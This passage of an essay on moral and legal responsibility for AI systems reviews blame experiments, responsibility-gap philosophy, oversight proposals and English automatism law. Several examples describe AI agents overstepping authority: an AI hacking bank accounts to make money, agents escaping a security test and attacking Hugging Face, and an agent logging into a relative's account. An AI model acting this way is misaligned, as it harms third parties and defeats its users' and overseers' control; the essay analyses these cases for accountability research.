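|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.8 | 76.5 | 60.9 | 54.6 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 73.0 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| 60% | 42.5 | 64.6 | 34.1 | 63.0 |
| 80% | 32.2 | 61.0 | 29.4 | 63.5 |

On average, contestants' credit now varied little with the odds, but a later analysis sorted the 41 people who judged them into two groups that disagreed. Fourteen doubted that anyone could foresee where a spinner would stop, and they gave more credit for the likelier colour. The other 27 were more willing to believe in the skill and gave more credit for the less likely colour. The people who judged goalkeepers also split, into 9 doubters and 32 believers. How much credit people gave for a surprising success therefore depended on whether they thought skill could explain it.

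### From the act to the kind of person

Gerstenberg and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. An observer starts with some view of how common each type of player is and revises it after seeing what the player does, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(type | act) ∝ P(act | type) × P(type)

Suppose a goalkeeper dives towards the 20% corner and the ball goes into the other one. An average or skilled goalkeeper would probably have gone the other way, so the dive suggests that he is unskilled. Participants put the chance that he was unskilled at 61%, average at 24% and skilled at 15%.

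The researchers then worked out how well such a goalkeeper should do in future, on a scale where an unskilled player scores 0, an average one 0.63 and a skilled one 1. His expected score is 0.24 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.30. This is 0.28 lower than the 0.58 expected of a goalkeeper nobody has seen play, and the model converts the difference into blame. When a goalkeeper saved a shot in the 20% corner, participants thought it 68% likely that he was skilled. His expected score rose by 0.23, which the model converts into credit.

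The other part of the model is whether the act made a difference to the outcome. An act is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Otherwise, the model counts how many other things would have had to change to make it pivotal. If that number is N, the act's pivotality is 1/(N + 1). Suppose a candidate wins an election by five votes to two. None of her five supporters was pivotal, but each would have been if one of the others had voted the other way, so N is 1 and each supporter's pivotality is ½. The model adds the two parts together:

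Responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected performance) + w₂ × (pivotality)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part matters, and α adjusts the result to the rating scale.

The third experiment tested pivotality with 41 people and a story about gardeners. Each gardener chose between a fertiliser with a 70% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 30% chance, and participants learned whether the other fertiliser would have worked. When a gardener chose the 30% fertiliser and the flower failed, average blame was 74 if the other fertiliser would have worked and 36 if it would have failed too. When a gardener chose the 70% fertiliser and the flower failed, the figures were 33 and 20.

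Across the second and third experiments, the model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.86. The correlation was 0.70 when the model used only the change in expectation and 0.63 when it used only pivotality. A rival model based on whether the person had made the better bet, as Johnson and Rips's account suggests, reached 0.66. These figures exclude the first experiment because its participants did not say what type of player they thought they were judging.

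The fit is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated the changes in expectation from participants' own opinions about each player's type. The fit shows that credit and blame go together with those opinions, but not that the model could have predicted the ratings from the odds alone.

The unexpected choice in these experiments was also always the worse bet on the published odds, so they cannot show how people would judge an act that was rare but plainly sensible, such as the driver's detour. If the model is right, the dispatcher should learn little about the driver from the detour once he hears about the bridge, since most competent drivers would also have avoided the bridge. If he never hears about it, he may credit her with local knowledge or attribute the result to luck. Either way, she should get less credit if the parcels would have arrived on time by any route.

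Judgments may also depend on whether people compare an agent with its own record or with the records of others. Gerstenberg and colleagues imagine the basketball player Michael Jordan, who averaged about 30 points a game, scoring 18 in a game that his team loses. That is poor for Jordan but excellent for most players, so fans can choose the comparison that fits their opinion of him. Participants in the experiments saw each player act only once, so the results could not show which comparison people prefer.

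The model resembles Hume's view that people blame someone for what an act shows about her character. However, it describes how people judge acts in games and gardening, where the relevant trait is skill. The researchers say that a model of moral judgements would also need to include traits such as honesty and fairness.

### Robots that drop things and robots that throw them

There is some evidence that people hold a machine responsible when its behaviour surprises them. Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions* that people are willing to hold a robot responsible when it does something that neither its user nor its programmer could have predicted. They were replying to Clark and Fischer's framework for how people interpret social robots, which they think overlooks this willingness.

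In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Franklin and others found that mock jurors judging road accidents blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. In another experiment, people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers had made mistakes. But these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of surprise, because human and automated drivers differ in many other ways.

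van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, came closer to isolating it. They showed 63 people videos of NAO robots, which are small and humanoid, failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability. The others saw it grip the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it could not be bothered. The dropped giraffe looks like uncontrolled behaviour, while the thrown one looks like a decision.

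On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the throwing robots higher for agency, meaning control over the situation and the ability to make their own decisions (2.80 against 2.12). They also blamed these robots more (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in them, but they were no angrier with them and no keener to put them away or sell them. People who fail through lack of effort usually provoke such reactions. Both average blame ratings were near the bottom of the scale.

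Participants also found the throwing robots more surprising. When the researchers adjusted for how predictable each robot had seemed, the difference in blame disappeared, although a smaller difference in agency remained. So participants may have blamed the robots because they were surprising rather than because they seemed lazy.

This is plausible but far from certain. Participants gave all their ratings at about the same time, and the difference in blame also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for agency instead of predictability. Surprise may have made the robots look like agents, or the throwing may have surprised people because it looked deliberate. A better test would compare two robots that throw the giraffe away, one of which has often done so before.

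People may also infer too much from a robot's behaviour. The correspondence bias is the tendency to attribute what someone does to their character even when their situation explains it well. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots*, participants showed this bias more strongly towards robots than towards humans. If people react to software in the same way, they may be quick to decide what sort of system they are dealing with, which would be a mistake with a model whose answers vary from run to run.

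### How predictable a machine feels

How much a machine surprises someone depends on how well they think they can predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this perception. People rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", on a seven-point scale, and their score is the average.

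The statements cover three aspects of predictability. The epistemic aspect is whether the person has seen enough of the system's behaviour, and the aleatory aspect is whether the system behaves consistently or at random. Someone can know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. The effective aspect is whether the person feels able to predict the system overall. When 200 people rated an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes, their scores on the three aspects were so similar that a single average is enough for most purposes.

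Schuff and colleagues then gave another 200 people a real program, which judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. Participants saw 20 examples, tried to predict how the program would judge new sentences, and filled in the questionnaire. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the word scores.

The noise made participants' predictions of the program worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. How able they felt was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted (r = 0.05). An analysis that controlled for factors such as trust and time taken did find that participants who felt more able predicted somewhat better. Participants who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

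The format of the program's explanations had the opposite effect to noise. Highlighting the important words in a review made people feel more able to predict the program than showing the same information in a bar chart, but it did not improve their predictions. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for understanding the program. Participants had no opinions of their own about the coloured shapes, and in that task their ratings did differ between more and less predictable versions.

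Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake, because they can usually think of a sensible answer to their own question and may assume the chatbot will give it. When it does something else, they may see this as a sudden change of character, although its answers have varied all along.

Some people like AI to be a little unpredictable. While developing the questionnaire, the researchers asked 20 people what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way", and mentioned racing games in which it is hard to tell whether an opponent is a person or a program. Another expected a future AI with conscious thought to be slightly unpredictable. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the preference is.

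People probably want less unpredictability from a machine that is supposed to follow orders. In *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015), 23 people steered LEGO robots around a course by voice. Some robots went wrong at random on 30% of commands. Others were predictable, including some that always turned the wrong way on one command.

Each participant then helped the robot with a tedious task, comparing pairs of tones, and could end it at any time by saying that two tones were the same. People spent longer helping predictable robots, which the researchers took as a sign of patience. Some of those whose robot had one consistent fault stopped using the faulty command, which isn't possible when faults are random. The unpredictable robots seemed a little more human-like, but with so few participants this difference could easily be due to chance.

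### Calling a machine an autonomous robot

People may also blame a machine more because of what it is called. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, including one in which a metal rod on a production line went through a worker's shoulder. Each account had two versions, which differed only in whether they called the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine".

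The 145 participants in the first study rated the robots slightly higher on both agency and blame, by about 0.3 points each on a seven-point scale. A second study with 143 people produced similar results. In both studies, a statistical analysis suggested that people blamed the robots more in part because they saw them as having more agency. Perceived capacity to feel did not seem to explain the difference, because participants thought that robots and machines had almost none.

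*Hazardous machinery* leaves open whether a machine's apparent feelings ever affect how responsible people hold it. Dawtry and Callan's participants attributed so little feeling to the equipment that the studies could hardly have detected such an effect. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people held a robot more responsible when they thought it had emotions.

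In their third study, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid, after which a civilian girl died. Participants blamed the robot more when the description gave it more sophisticated abilities (3.53 against 2.95 out of 7). But in these stories, greater blame for the robot did not reduce blame for the people involved. Participants blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator considerably more than the robot, and that blame was about the same in both versions. In the first study, blame for the manager in charge of safety was also about the same whether the equipment was a robot or a machine.

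In the first two studies, the blame score averaged three ratings, one of which was whether the robot or machine had caused the accident. The scores may therefore partly reflect causal responsibility, which even salt on a ship's sensors can have, rather than moral blame. The third study left that rating out, so its results are better evidence of moral blame.

### Guilty minds and lucky outcomes

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people attribute to robots the states of mind that make a person guilty, such as knowing about a risk. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew or did not know about the pollution. Either a dry season led to serious illness,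 or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect. For all three kinds of agent, participants thought the act was more wrong, and Jarvis more blameworthy, if he knew. Knowledge here means that the agent foresaw the consequences of the act, whereas the goalkeeper experiments varied whether an observer would expect the act itself.

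To test whether people meant it when they said that the robot knew, the researchers offered more cautious wordings, such as that it "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" in quotation marks. Participants were no more likely to prefer these for the robot than for the human. This does not show that they had a considered view about robot minds, because people routinely say that a phone thinks it is in another city, and few would choose a different verb if a questionnaire offered one.

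Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, whereas earlier research had found that humans usually get more blame for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm is serious, people want to hold a human responsible, so they minimize the robot's guilt. The finding needs repeating, because the difference was barely statistically significant for the robot that knew about the pollution and not significant for the one that didn't.

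If the effect is real, it could cause problems for systems that learn from human feedback. People who criticized a robot more harshly when its gamble succeeded than when it ended in disaster would be teaching it the wrong lesson about taking risks.

### When an AI chooses harmful means

The experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) is closer to the case of the ink-buying agent that logs in to a relative's account. In it, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not requested.

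Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses and rated it higher for foreseeability. When they explained their answers, 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy.

These participants blamed the machine more than the human, whereas Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed the human more. The human's role probably explains much of the difference. An officer or a safety manager has a duty to prevent accidents, while this user had made an innocent request. Participants compared only the AI and the user, so the ratings do not show how much blame they would have given the company that built the system. Since everyone read the same story, the experiment also does not show whether people blamed the AI because its method was unexpected or because it was criminal.

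### Giving blame and deserving it

These experiments measure how people assign blame when asked to in a questionnaire, not whether a machine deserves it. Most philosophers think that blaming a robot makes no sense. Stuart and Kneer describe several accounts of blame. On one, to blame someone is to judge that she has shown ill will or deserves a poor moral grade. On another, blame involves feelings such as resentment. On a third, its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. Many philosophers think that a robot is not a suitable target for blame on any of these accounts. Dawtry and Callan likewise call blaming an unfeeling machine seemingly pointless, because doing so can neither avenge the harm nor deter another.

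The experiments give some reason to distrust the judgements. Participants assigned more blame for the same accident when the equipment had a different name, although some may have taken the word "autonomous" to describe what it could do. If van der Woerdt and Haselager are right about surprise, people could also blame a robot less for throwing toys away if it did so more often.

These judgements still matter, since they could influence whom people sue, sack or forgive. But blaming a machine is different from deciding who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected the developers to pay more.

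## Whether failure to predict an AI removes responsibility

People in surveys may expect developers and users to pay for harm that machines cause, but that does not show that any of them deserves blame when nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody does. He was writing about "learning automata", machines that keep changing their behaviour as they interact with people and their surroundings. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise it in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), his argument runs roughly as follows:

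1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know what it will do.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict a machine that keeps learning.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias concluded that society must either do without learning machines or accept that nobody will be to blame for some of the harm they do.

The argument works only if "know" and "control" mean the same thing throughout. Nobody could have known that the ink-buying agent would order 61 cartridges on a particular Tuesday, but its owner could have known that such agents sometimes get quantities wrong, and could have set the payment card to refuse large sums. Requiring foresight of the particular event would excuse a man who fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. If responsibility requires only foresight of the type of event, the people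 who build and use learning machines often meet that requirement.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems, and that Matthias described only the gap in culpability, or blameworthiness.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
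| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's software that outsiders cannot examine |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm | A manager looks only at the technical benefits of AI |

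Unpredictability contributes most directly to the gap in culpability, but it is not that gap's only cause. Large organisations could produce such gaps long before machines could learn, because many people contribute to what an organisation does. An automated car adds more contributors, including the manufacturer, its software suppliers, the agencies that set standards and the other drivers whose data trained the system.

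Even a predictable program can leave a gap in responsibility. Suppose a welfare office uses software that always applies the same rule, but the contractor that wrote the software keeps the rule secret. Claimants may soon learn to predict when they will be refused, but nobody at the office can tell them why.

Making every system explainable would not be enough either. Experts might work out months after a crash why the car turned left, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this does not mean anyone could have understood the danger in time to prevent the crash.

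### Choosing to take a known risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, challenges Matthias with the case of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway and seriously injures a cyclist during a seizure. Like the van driver who ignores her doctor's warning, she is responsible because she chose to take a known risk, even though she could not predict when the seizure would come.

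The owner of a self-driving car is in a similar position. He cannot predict when or where it will make a mistake, but he knows, or should know, that it might hit a cyclist. The chapter also compares a commander who uses an autonomous weapon with an officer who arms a child soldier. The officer cannot control what the child does with the gun, but most people would hold him responsible if the child killed civilians.

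Some ethicists who write about autonomous weapons say that people make a "moral gambit" when they design or deploy a weapon without being able to foresee all its effects, hope that the bad ones never occur, and accept responsibility if they do. They accept it as individuals, not merely as holders of a post. These ethicists think the gambit is permissible for weapons meant to disable equipment or incapacitate people, but not for weapons meant to kill.

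Accepting responsibility in advance is useful when a dozen people could otherwise each blame someone else. But it cannot make a risk permissible, since the people the weapon might hurt have not agreed to that risk. People also cannot escape responsibility by declining to accept it, just as the driver with epilepsy could not.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also blame a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. In these cases the unpredictability is a reason to blame the person, because she knew about it when she made her decision. They are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less say in what managers decide.

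This reasoning needs a standard for which risks are acceptable. Every driver knows that she could have a first seizure at the wheel, but few people would blame her for driving. The driver with epilepsy is to blame only if taking the risk was unreasonable, perhaps because she had ignored her doctor or could easily have taken the bus.

Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but a bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society can accept such failures from AI too. They would require the risk to be as low as is technically feasible, and would protect each person involved as well as reducing the total harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for systems that behave in new ways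 and that many companies influence. They do not want engineers to settle it alone.

The handbook chapter also allows that a real gap in responsibility may remain when people could not have foreseen even the type of harm. How often that happens depends on how broadly we describe the type. For example, OpenAI had enough warning to foresee that its agents might break out of a security test, but not necessarily that they would attack Hugging Face.

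### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. He is concerned with answerability, and he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- she caused the harm or contributed to it, and
- she had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it applies even if she did nothing wrong. Unlike strict liability in law, it requires her only to account for what happened, not to pay or accept punishment.

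Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks that the parents have a right to an answer, even if they already know that he took care. The answer may be short. The driver could say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and acknowledge what the family has lost.

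Kiener supports this by drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who promised his children a day at the beach but could not take them still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener thinks the lorry driver's obligation to protect pedestrians similarly now requires the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. He presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes them, not as conclusive proof.

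Philosophers who tie answerability to a person's judgement disagree. Shoemaker says that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the death does not reflect any judgement he made and he has no reason to change how he drives. One could also think that the driver ought to speak to the parents out of decency without thinking that he is morally responsible for the death. Smith's view does not make the van driver answerable for the swerve, whereas Kiener's probably would, even if it was her first seizure.

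Kiener applies his condition to a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but the sensors sometimes register a brief gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's claim that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", and holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole accident because both contributed to it and both had an obligation to guard against crashes.

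Testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable too, but not for harm they did not contribute to. Suppose Dan's settings cause the car to crash, and Carol's backup system would have made it crash if his settings had not. Carol is not answerable for the crash, because her system did not contribute to it.

So many people are answerable that demanding an answer from all of them would be impractical, and picking a few arbitrarily would be unfair. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer, which would let the victims hold that person answerable without singling anyone out unfairly.

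Matthias could object that answerability is irrelevant because his argument was about blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where something we need is missing. He thinks that if people reliably gave proper answers, we would not need blame unless the answers revealed that someone was at fault.

Kiener's reply is convincing about truly blameless accidents, where a demand for blame would only produce a scapegoat. The handbook chapter adds that a programmer may be able to prevent a repetition without anyone being punished, and that a funeral can affirm a victim's worth. But the reply relies heavily on people giving honest answers. A company that had to explain every accident and faced nothing worse might come to treat explanations as a routine burden.

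### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to prevent gaps by designing systems for "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, which has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
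- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, knows that she may have to answer for it, and is capable of meeting that responsibility.

Tracking applies Fischer and Ravizza's idea of reasons-responsiveness to the people and machines together, so a human operator can provide some of the responsiveness. Neither condition requires anyone to predict each action. When the ink-buying agent goes to a stationer two towns away, it surprises its owner but tracks his reasons, provided it would have waited if he had preferred to wait. The order for 61 cartridges does not track his reasons, because the fault would have scrambled the quantity whatever he wanted.

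A system can also be under meaningful control when nobody is watching it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that an autonomous weapon could meet the conditions for such control on a present-day battlefield, where the morally important features are too hard for a machine to interpret.

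The tracing condition makes it harder to use a junior employee as a scapegoat. A company cannot meet it just by putting her in the driver's seat and telling her to watch the road for eight hours, because she must also have the training and practical ability to intervene. If nobody in the organisation has both the knowledge and the ability, the condition is unmet even before an accident, and the company can find this out by checking.

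The idea of tracking does not settle whose reasons a system should follow. A weapon that perfectly tracked the reasons of a murderous commander would be under his control, but not in the sense people wanted. If the system should instead track good reasons that apply to everybody, it is unclear why any particular person should answer for what it does.

### Setting an agent's rules in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by looking at people's roles. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary sorts her messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would lose the benefit of having a secretary if she had to approve every step, but she might notice harm too late if she looked only at overall patterns afterwards.

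They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must ask her. Many of the commitments come from her roles, such as her duty to supervise her students and her institution's requirement that she keep certain work confidential. She later compares the agenda with the agent's records and revises the agenda.

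On this account, she meets her obligation to guard against harm by setting and maintaining the agenda. If harm within the scope of her role occurs anyway, she is strictly answerable for it. She may be able to show that nothing was wrong with what the agent did, or admit that something was wrong but explain why it would be unfair to blame her. If she can do neither, she may be blamed.

Suppose the agenda forbids the agent to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group without asking, but a random fault attaches a collaborator's manuscript to a routine reply to a journalist. The collaborator can demand an answer from the head of the group, who can show him the rule and her record of regular checks, and will probably apologise. But if the agenda was sound and she had no warning of the fault, she is not to blame.

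The company that supplied the agent must explain why its software did not enforce the rule. Baum and colleagues treat this as a design failure that the company must answer for. The company is to blame if it skipped reasonable tests or left out an obvious safeguard. If it did neither, there may be nobody to blame, but two parties still owe the collaborator a full account.

Now suppose that the fault affects one item in 10,000 at random, and that the agent handles 240 items a day. The fault will then occur about once every 42 working days on average. She can never predict which item it will affect, but after two or three incidents she knows the type of harm and roughly how often to expect it. If she then changes nothing, her excuse becomes weaker, even though the fault is still just as random.

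In another version, the agent makes an unusual choice that its instructions allow. The agenda permits it to move appointments and puts students' urgent needs ahead of publicity. On the morning of a long-planned newspaper interview, a student writes that she will miss her thesis deadline without help. The agent cancels the interview and gives her the slot, which it has never done before. The article appears without mentioning the group's collaborators, who complain.

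The head of the group must answer to the collaborators for this too, but she can defend it. She put students first, she still thinks she was right, and the agent did what she would have wanted. The provider has little to explain, because its software followed the agenda. If she decides the interview should have gone ahead, the fault lies in her agenda, and the collaborators can ask whether she should have thought of such a case.

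A series of ordinary decisions can be harder to defend than one unusual one. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as the slot already being taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students. The head of the group never wrote down that supervision mattered, but she would reject this pattern if she saw it. If she did not look at the records, she could be to blame even though every refusal was within the rules.

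She needs good records to tell these cases apart. If the log records only that the agent sent the manuscript, she cannot know whether it was attached because of a fault or because the agent judged that the journalist should see it. She would still owe the collaborator an answer, but she would not know whether to ask the provider for a repair or rewrite her agenda.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people could follow the procedure only for show, producing agendas and inspection reports that nobody uses, and that it takes a lot of time and attention. They think nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that cannot follow an agenda or keep records that a person can check.

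### An impossibility theorem for accountability

Baum and colleagues leave out cases in which several agents or several people in charge interact, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some such groups nobody can assign responsibility legitimately. They define a legitimate assignment by four rules:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
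2. Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups in which people and AI systems influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor acts on an AI's advice and the AI then adapts to what she did. It assumes that each AI acts partly on a policy that people would approve and partly on a policy of its own. It also assumes that an agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if the agent's actions affect that outcome, and that each loop settles into a single stable result.

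The autonomy score Λ runs from 0 to 1. For each AI, it is the product of two numbers: how often the AI acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The AI with the lowest score sets Λ for the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. Each share is therefore at most 1 − Λ, and n members can bear at most n(1 − Λ) between them. The shares cannot reach 100% if

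Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the members can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, which leaves 10% with nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested this on 3,000 simulated groups, but the simulations used the same formulas, so they check only the calculation, not whether real groups fit the model.

The rules can conflict even when no AI is present. Suppose a motorist overtakes on a blind bend, which carries a 1% chance of a crash, and she crashes. She could foresee the crash with a probability of 1%, so her share of responsibility cannot exceed 1%. If nobody else contributed, the other 99% cannot be assigned to anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate assignment is always possible in groups without loops, but they assume in their argument that the foreseen probabilities add up to at least 100%.

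Most people would hold the motorist fully responsible, because she knowingly took an unreasonable risk. She does not bear only a hundredth of the responsibility just because the risk was small. Kiener also rejects the "pie" model, in which shares of responsibility must add up to 100%. On his view, each member of the loop could be fully answerable.

The step from unpredictable actions to unforeseeable outcomes is doubtful too, as the example of Deep Blue showed.

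The theorem is therefore a better argument against dividing responsibility into percentages than against holding people responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, and say the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Their rules also let AI systems hold shares of responsibility, which most philosophers would reject.

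### Whether the AI itself could be responsible

If an AI could be responsible for what it did, there might be no gap to fill. List argues that an AI could at least have free will, which many people regard as a precondition for responsibility. He sets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
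- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List thinks we have good reason to credit people with these capacities because doing so explains their conduct so well. Nobody has found anything else in the brain that makes choices free. People are made of cells that have no minds of their own, so having mindless parts doesn't rule out free will in a computer. If we could best explain an AI's behaviour in the same way, it would have free will in the same practical sense.

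List rejects unpredictability as a test. The fault that causes the ink-buying agent to order 61 cartridges makes the agent less predictable, but does not make the order its choice. The purchase from the distant stationer looks much more like a choice, even if the owner could have predicted it by running a copy of the agent.

However, responsibility seems to require more than List's conditions. He thinks humans share free will with other complex animals, but people do not hold a cat morally responsible for killing a bird. The cat presumably does not understand moral reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise. Some AI systems may understand them better than a cat does. Several of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised, although this does not prove that they understood why that mattered.

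*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a responsible agent must be able to feel the effects of praise and punishment, physically or mentally, and concludes that it would be absurd to hold current AI systems responsible. This ability is not enough to make an agent responsible, since dogs feel pain and people do not hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

The chapter does not rule out a change in this. It describes a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells, one at a time, with microchips that do the same job. If the person could still feel pain at the end, being made of chips would not by itself prevent a machine from feeling pain.

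The requirement to feel something makes most sense if responsibility means being a suitable target for punishment. Feelings are less obviously necessary for being answerable, because an AI can already respond when asked for its reasons. But the kind of answer Kiener has in mind also assures victims that the person giving it respects their rights and will continue to do so. A language model's apology offers little such assurance, particularly when its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its behaviour.

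Even if an AI were responsible for its actions, people would still be responsible for theirs. A delivery company that knowingly hires a reckless driver has to answer for hiring him, although he is also responsible for how he drives. If the ink-buying agent were one day responsible for logging in to a relative's account, its owner would still have to explain why he had let it read the email containing the password.

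## What the law treats as foreseeable

The owner of the ink-buying agent might satisfy his relative with an honest explanation, but a court would have to decide whether he owed the relative money. Judges decided cases about surprising harm long before computers existed, mostly involving drivers, children and animals. English courts excuse some people who lose control of their bodies, but they often hold people liable for harm that nobody could have predicted in detail.

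### Losing control as a defence

In English criminal law, automatism is a complete defence for someone who was not consciously in control of her body. Textbook examples include a driver knocked unconscious by a stone and a driver attacked by a swarm of bees. H. L. A. Hart thought that such cases lack a vital link between mind and body, so there is not really a human action.

The defence of automatism requires a total loss of control. In one case, a lorry driver claimed that a monotonous motorway had put him into a kind of trance, but the Court of Appeal held that partial control rules out the defence. The van driver could not plead automatism for speeding through the pedestrian street, however flustered she was, because she was steering and braking throughout.

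She may also lose the defence if she could reasonably have foreseen losing control because of something she did or failed to do, such as taking insulin and then skipping meals. This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's idea of tracing. For some offences, she must actually have known of the risk. In a 1983 case, a diabetic man injured someone after taking insulin without enough food, and the court saw no evidence that he knew this could make him lose control. The risk was not common knowledge even among diabetics.

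Courts can be lenient about this kind of fault. In a case reported in 2006, a woman with diabetes had suffered three attacks of low blood sugar without warning. Her doctors had advised her to check her blood sugar before driving, but she did not do so on the day of a fatal crash. The judge found that she was not at fault and directed the jury to acquit her. That seems generous, since she knew about this type of danger and had a simple way to check for it.

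The van driver who had a seizure would probably be found not guilty by reason of insanity, rather than simply acquitted. English courts distinguish losses of control with an external cause, such as a blow to the head, from those with an internal cause, such as epilepsy, which they generally treat as a "disease of the mind". A diabetic's loss of control has an external cause if she took insulin and forgot to eat, but an internal one if she forgot the insulin. The burden of proof also differs, since the prosecution must disprove ordinary automatism but a defendant must prove insanity.

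On its page *The defence of insanity*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls these decisions incoherent and says the label "insane" is simply wrong for people with epilepsy. It has included the subject in its current programme but has not started work on it. The distinction seems a poor way to judge responsibility, because a person can have equally little control whether the cause is inside or outside her body.

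In civil cases, a driver who loses control through no fault of his own can also avoid liability. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver with an undiagnosed condition crashed into a building when his blood sugar fell. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent, because he neither knew nor should have known that he was unfit to drive.

### Foreseeing a type of harm

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable type. She does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

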